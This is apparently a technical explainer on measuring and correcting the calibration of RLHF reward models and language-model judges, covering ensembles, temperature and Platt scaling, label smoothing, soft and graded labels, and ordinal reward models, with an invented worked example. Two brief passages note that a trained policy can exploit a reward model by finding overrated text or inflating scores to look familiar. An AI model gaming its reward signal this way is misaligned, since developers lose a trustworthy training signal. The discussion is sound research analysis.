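A single reward model's prediction of 50% can mean that people are evenly split or that the model doesn't know what they prefer. An ensemble of reward models can in principle distinguish these cases. If every member predicts 50%, people are probably split, but if half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the members have learned different things and their average of 50% deserves little trust.

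Gleave and Irving tested this idea on summaries. Each member of their ensemble had its own random final layer and was trained with a random weight of 0 or 2 on each comparison. They used a reward model trained on the full dataset as an oracle, so that they knew the right answers exactly. They drew labels at random from the oracle's predictions, trained the ensemble on a subset, and measured how far its predictions were from the oracle's on each pair.

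The averaged predictions of such models were well calibrated against human choices, but disagreement between ensemble members predicted error poorly. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, which accounts for about 13% of the variation. Choosing the pairs with the most disagreement for labelling also worked no better than choosing pairs at random.

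Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained language model. An error from pretraining, or from a habit of the annotators, will tend to appear in every member, so the members will agree on the wrong answer. Gleave and Irving suggest pretraining several different language models or using ensembles with thousands of members.

*RewardUQ* compared two kinds of ensemble with two other ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, and found that no method was consistently best. One of the other methods switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the score changes. The other gives each score a range, which widens when the model's internal representation of the text is unlike those of the training comparisons. The upper and lower bounds on the predicted probabilities were nearly always valid on RewardBench,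 with an average error below 0.01, but very wide bounds would also pass that test. The researchers chose not to test the methods in reinforcement learning, where a policy might find text that the reward model overrates with apparent certainty.

LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar text from the scores alone, using

−log(e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

A high value is supposed to mean that the pair is unlike the training data. When an ordinary pair was compared with a pair of translated summaries, the translated pair had the higher value 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The measure has a serious weakness for policies trained against the reward model, because its value falls as the two scores rise. The more a policy inflates its scores, the more familiar its outputs appear.

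## Correcting a miscalibrated reward model

The simplest correction rescales a reward model's scores without retraining it. This removes general over- or underconfidence without reducing accuracy. Errors that differ between kinds of text require a more detailed correction or different training.

### Dividing every score by one number

Temperature scaling divides every score by a number T, the temperature, so the predicted preference probability becomes σ(Δ/T). The T that best fits held-out comparisons is the reciprocal of the calibration slope. The invented test set of 1,000 comparisons has a slope of 0.70, so T is 1/0.70, or about 1.43. The table shows the effect, assuming that each comparison's confidence equals the mean for its bin.

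| Original confidence | Confidence after dividing by 1.43 | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.535 | 0.53 | +0.005 |
| 0.65 | 0.607 | 0.62 | −0.013 |
| 0.75 | 0.683 | 0.70 | −0.017 |
| 0.85 | 0.771 | 0.78 | −0.009 |
| 0.95 | 0.887 | 0.86 | +0.027 |

ECE falls from 0.043 to about 0.012, and log loss from 0.626 to 0.616. Accuracy stays at 65.7%.

The new ECE is misleadingly low. Even a perfectly calibrated model with these confidences would have an ECE of about 0.025 on 1,000 comparisons by chance alone. The corrected model's ECE is lower than that because T was fitted to these same choices, including their random noise. A fair test would require fitting T on one set of prompts and measuring calibration on another.

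T is also uncertain. The slope's standard error of 0.064 puts T between about 1.2 and 1.7, so the corrected confidence in the top bin could be from 84% to 92%. With only 100 comparisons of this kind, the standard error would be 0.20, and the tester could not be sure that the model was overconfident.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report good results from about 100 labels in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, but they were correcting language-model judges that estimate whether an answer is right. The number of labels needed depends on how widely the scores are spread, because pairs with nearly equal scores provide little information about the scale of the scores.

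### Errors that depend on the text

A single temperature cannot correct a model that is overconfident on one topic and underconfident on another. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a two-parameter correction to judgments of mathematics answers and applied it to four other areas. One of their two judges used a language model's probabilities for the possible verdicts. The correction lowered this judge's ECE from 0.133 to 0.062 on mathematics but raised it in all four other areas. The largest increase was on following precise instructions, from 0.199 to 0.300.

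The other judge, which their company had built, improved in all four areas. Its ECE on code was still 0.142, but refitting the correction on 100 code answers lowered it to 0.090. The correction did not always carry over even within mathematics. On problems that the policy mostly failed, this judge assigned answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were.

A separate temperature for each topic is easy to apply to a reward model, because both outputs in a comparison answer the same prompt and so share a topic. Length is different, since one output may be much longer than the other. Here the tester can fit

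P(A preferred to B) = σ(aΔ + c · (length of A − length of B)),

which has the same form as Wang and colleagues' adjustment for style. If the model overrates long outputs, c is negative. The corrected difference is the difference between two values of a · r + c · length, so each output still has a single score that can serve as a reward. The same method works for the source of a text, with a constant for each source in place of the length term.

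*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) corrects for length without using human choices. It estimates how scores vary with the number of characters, using a regression that gives the most weight to outputs of similar length, and removes this trend as bias. The regression uses only lengths and scores, so it cannot distinguish a bias from a real preference for longer outputs. A developer should therefore check the corrected scores against human choices.

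### More flexible maps

A tester can also replace σ(Δ/T) with a different curve. Platt scaling, for example, adds a constant b to predict σ(aΔ + b). *WildReward* (2026) applies it to score differences on a reward-model benchmark, and Agnihotri and Kapoor apply it to single answers.

The constant b makes sense for single answers, where a judge may be too generous overall, but it is awkward for comparisons. If b is 0.2 and two outputs have equal scores, whichever one the tester lists first gets a 55% chance of being preferred. Fitting the curve to |Δ| instead removes the dependence on order but creates a jump, because even the smallest lead then gives 55% confidence in the higher-scoring output.

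For comparisons, a better second parameter is e, the share of choices that people make at random, which Christiano and colleagues set at 10%. The predicted probability is then (1 − e)σ(Δ/T) + e/2. This formula suits a reward model whose accuracy stops rising at high confidence.

The most flexible maps assume almost nothing about the curve's shape. One replaces each prediction with the accuracy of its bin, and another uses the CORP merging algorithm. Both need much more data than rescaling. In the example, the bin method would give an ECE of exactly zero on the same 1,000 comparisons, but sampling error would make the new predictions wrong by about 2.5 percentage points on average. Sampling error in T moves the predictions by only about 0.9 points, so the bin method needs roughly eight times as many comparisons to be equally precise. It may still be the better choice if rescaling leaves large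 errors.

Probabilities corrected in this way may not correspond to any set of scores. They are fine for forecasting win rates, but reinforcement learning needs a score for each output.

ECE is a poor metric for choosing between corrections because a constant prediction can bring it to zero, as Shen et al. and Agnihotri and Kapoor point out. Log loss or the Brier score on fresh comparisons is safer.

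### What rescaling does in reinforcement learning

Suppose the developer trains a policy to maximise its average score minus β times its KL divergence from the starting policy. Dividing the scores by T gives

E[r]/T − β · KL = (1/T) · (E[r] − βT · KL).

Dividing the rewards by T is equivalent to keeping the original rewards and multiplying the penalty by T, because the two objectives differ only by a factor of 1/T, which does not affect which policy is best. With T = 1.43, a penalty of 0.10 acts like one of 0.143, so the policy stays closer to its starting point.

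The best policy under this objective gives each output a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β). Suppose two outputs were equally likely at the start and their original scores differ by 2 points. With β = 0.5, the policy produces the higher-scoring output 55 times as often as the other under the original scores, and 16 times as often under the rescaled scores. If β is 1 and the scores are calibrated, this ratio equals the odds that people prefer one output to the other, so an output that 73% of people prefer would appear 73 times for every 27 appearances of the alternative.

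A developer who has already found the best β by trial and error gains nothing from rescaling, because the best penalty for the new scores is β/T. Rescaling is more useful for comparing reward models, since the same β then has a similar effect with each one. Training algorithms that divide each group of rewards by their standard deviation cancel out T. Agnihotri and Kapoor left out that step so that the scale of their rewards would matter.

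They also ran a rare test of whether a better-calibrated reward trains a better policy, using each of their two judges to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. On the policy's own answers, their company's judge had an ECE of 0.074, against 0.141 for the other. The resulting policies solved 76.8% and 75.5% of test problems, respectively. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.5 to +3.1 points, so the benefit is unproven. The better-calibrated judge also ranked answers more accurately, so any benefit may not be due to calibration.

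### Label smoothing

Label smoothing changes the training target for the chosen output from 1 to 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the score difference that minimizes the loss on a pair with one label is log 9, or about 2.2, instead of infinity. Training therefore no longer pushes score differences up without limit once the model has fitted every label.

Label smoothing gives the same expected loss as swapping a random share ε of the labels, so it pulls predictions towards 50%, as Shen and colleagues' label noise did. With ε = 0.1, a true frequency of 90% becomes a target of 82%. Smoothing should reduce accuracy less than real noise does, because it adds no random errors. But it makes an otherwise calibrated model underconfident, and a temperature below 1 is then needed to undo part of the effect.

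In *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested smoothing in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. GPT-4 rated the policy's answers 7.40 out of 10 without smoothing and 7.12 with ε at either 0.1 or 0.2. They give no calibration error for the smoothed models, so the result is evidence that smoothing lowers answer quality, but not that it improves calibration.

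### Soft labels from several annotators

If seven of ten annotators prefer A, a soft label sets the target at 0.7. The loss is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability that A is preferred. This equals the average loss over the ten individual labels, so soft labels have no advantage over training on every vote separately. They do improve on majority labels, which would set the target at 1. The best evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues' reward models on MultiPref, where using all the votes closed a gap of about 10 points between confidence and accuracy but lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

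Soft labels need several votes per pair, so a fixed number of votes covers fewer pairs. Li and colleagues trained language-model judges on 50,000 labels, collected either as several votes per pair or as single votes on more pairs, and the single votes gave better results. However, they used supervised training for the soft labels and reinforcement learning for the single votes, so the difference may be due to the training method as much as to the labels.

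### Graded strength of preference

Some datasets record how much better one output is than the other. Kim and colleagues turn a quality gap m into a target probability of σ(γm), where γ is a constant they tune. If γ is 1/3, a gap of 9 points on a ten-point scale gives a target of 95%, and a gap of 3 points gives 73%. They took the gaps from GPT-4's ratings in one dataset and from Reddit votes in another.

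On the RewardBench pairs that come from older preference datasets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with these targets had an ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.198 for ordinary DPO. Its accuracy on the same pairs was 67.7%, compared with 58.3% for ordinary DPO. Accuracy rose by almost as much as ECE fell, so the model may have become more accurate without expressing its uncertainty any better. However, the targets also seem to have restrained its confidence. In the third epoch, score differences on validation pairs rose sharply for the ordinary model but stayed moderate for the model trained with these targets.

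Both of those models were policies whose probabilities served as scores. For separate reward models, Kim and colleagues report accuracy but not calibration. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 63.6% to 65.7% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 73.3% to 74.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the larger model's accuracy on reasoning fell from 70.2% to 64.1%.

They chose γ by validation accuracy, which hardly depends on the scale of the scores. The targets match human choices only if people prefer the better output in a fraction σ(γm) of cases. A developer who wants calibration should choose γ by log loss on human choices, or fit a temperature afterwards.

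*HelpSteer2-Preference* compares two other ways of using the strength of a preference, and minimizing the loss in either one no longer gives calibrated probabilities. The margin loss, −log σ(Δ − m), requires a larger score difference Δ when the preference strength m is higher. If 73% of people prefer A and everyone reports a strength of 1, the loss is lowest at a score difference of 1.65, where the model predicts that 84% prefer A.

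The scaled loss multiplies each comparison's ordinary loss by m, the strength of the annotator's preference. If 60% of annotators prefer A with strength 3 and the rest prefer B with strength 1, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a probability of 1.8/2.2, or 82%, that A is preferred. That may be a reasonable measure of overall benefit, but it is higher than the 60% who chose A. The paper argues that the scaled loss improves accuracy because annotators make more mistakes when their preference is slight, so those labels should get less weight.

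### Models that predict a distribution of quality

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the single score with a probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The model reads one output at a time, and its probabilities for the digits 1 to 9 become the distribution. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

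P(A beats B) = Σᵢ P(A's rating = i) · P(B's rating < i).

A reward model that predicts a distribution over nine ratings for each output can assign high probabilities to both ends of the scale when an output divides opinion. It also does not have to follow the Bradley–Terry rule that score differences add up. However, the probability that one output is rated higher than the other does not include ties. If both outputs have a uniform distribution over the nine ratings, each beats the other with probability 44%, and they tie with probability 11%. To predict a forced choice, the developer has to divide the tie probability between the two outputs.

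A second training stage uses labels of good, normal or bad to push the ratings into the ranges 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3, respectively. On RewardBench, the ECE was 0.267 for the original 32-billion-parameter language model, 0.106 after preference training and 0.052 after the second stage. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 81.0% and then to 90.9%.

These figures compare predicted quality levels with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked, so they do not measure calibration to human choices. Training also started from a general language model, not a Bradley–Terry reward model. The same kind of model trained with the ordinary loss was 1.1 to 2.1 points less accurate across the benchmarks, but the paper gives no ECE for that version. Adding the quality labels lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score on the standard RewardBench test from 91.3% to 88.9%.

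### Judges trained to match a distribution of votes

Li and colleagues fine-tuned language models as judges that read two outputs and state the probability that the second is better. In the reinforcement-learning version, a judge that states p receives a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the vote went to the second output and 0 if not. This favours stating the actual share of votes. If 70% of votes go to the second output, the reward averages 0.79 for stating 70% and 0.70 for stating 100%. The table shows the results on their test pairs, which Gemini labelled. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the judge sided with the majority.

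| Method | Gemma 2 9B: ECE | Brier score | Agreement | Qwen 2.5 7B: ECE | Brier score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.129 | 0.142 | 80.7% | 0.210 | 0.213 | 73.8% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.083 | 0.122 | 80.7% | 0.153 | 0.165 | 74.0% |
| Supervised training on vote shares | 0.097 | 0.126 | 83.1% | 0.134 | 0.139 | 82.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on single votes | 0.088 | 0.095 | 87.1% | 0.102 | 0.110 | 85.8% |

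Li and colleagues write that fine-tuning beat the other methods on every metric, but temperature scaling had the lowest ECE on Gemma. Fine-tuning had a clearer advantage in agreement and Brier score because it taught the judges more about Gemini's preferences, which rescaling cannot do. The comparison does not include a fine-tuned judge that was then rescaled, which is the obvious next step.

Unlike an ordinary reward model, a judge that reads both outputs together may change its verdict when their order is reversed. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning also reduced this problem. The original Qwen judge gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, and the fine-tuned judge did so for 90%. Temperature scaling left the figure at 65%.

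Using such a judge to predict human choices instead of Gemini's would require a new test and probably a new temperature.

### Does rescaling remove the differences between model sizes?

No published study appears to have measured the calibration of reward models of several sizes before and after rescaling their scores. Gleave and Irving's plots and the ECE figures in *RewardUQ* use probabilities taken directly from the models' scores. Thies and colleagues leave methods for correcting miscalibration to future work.

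Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of both of Li and colleagues' judges, but the gap between them narrowed only from 0.082 to 0.070. This is the closest available evidence on the effect of scale, but it is weak and indirect because the two judges come from different model families and are close in size. The remaining gap does show that two models can differ in calibration for reasons other than the overall size of their scores, as Minderer and colleagues found with image classifiers.

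The missing experiment would take little extra work for anyone who already has a grid of trained models. They would need to fit one number per model, the temperature T that rescales its scores, and then measure ECE on a fresh set of test comparisons. If small and large models had the same ECE after rescaling, larger models would be better calibrated only because of the scale of their scores, and developers could get the same benefit by fitting T. Larger models would probably still have a lower log loss, because rescaling does not help a small model tell which response in a pair people prefer.

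### What to try first

The table assumes a plot of accuracy against confidence on held-out human choices.

| What the plot shows | What to try first |
|---|---|
| Gaps no larger than chance would produce | Leave the scores alone, or collect more test comparisons |
| Overconfidence throughout, growing with confidence | Divide the scores by a fitted T above 1 |
| Underconfidence throughout | Check that the test labels are individual votes, not majorities, then fit a T below 1 |
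| Accuracy that levels off at high confidence | Add a share of random choices to the formula |
| Overconfidence in some ranges and underconfidence in others | With several thousand comparisons, fit a flexible map for forecasts |
| Good calibration overall, but opposite errors on different topics | Fit a separate T for each topic |
| Errors mainly where the outputs differ in length | Add a length term and refit |
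| Good calibration on training pairs, overconfidence on new ones | Fit T now, and use fewer epochs or more comparisons next time |
| Good calibration on old outputs, errors on a new policy's outputs | Collect human choices between the new outputs before fitting anything |
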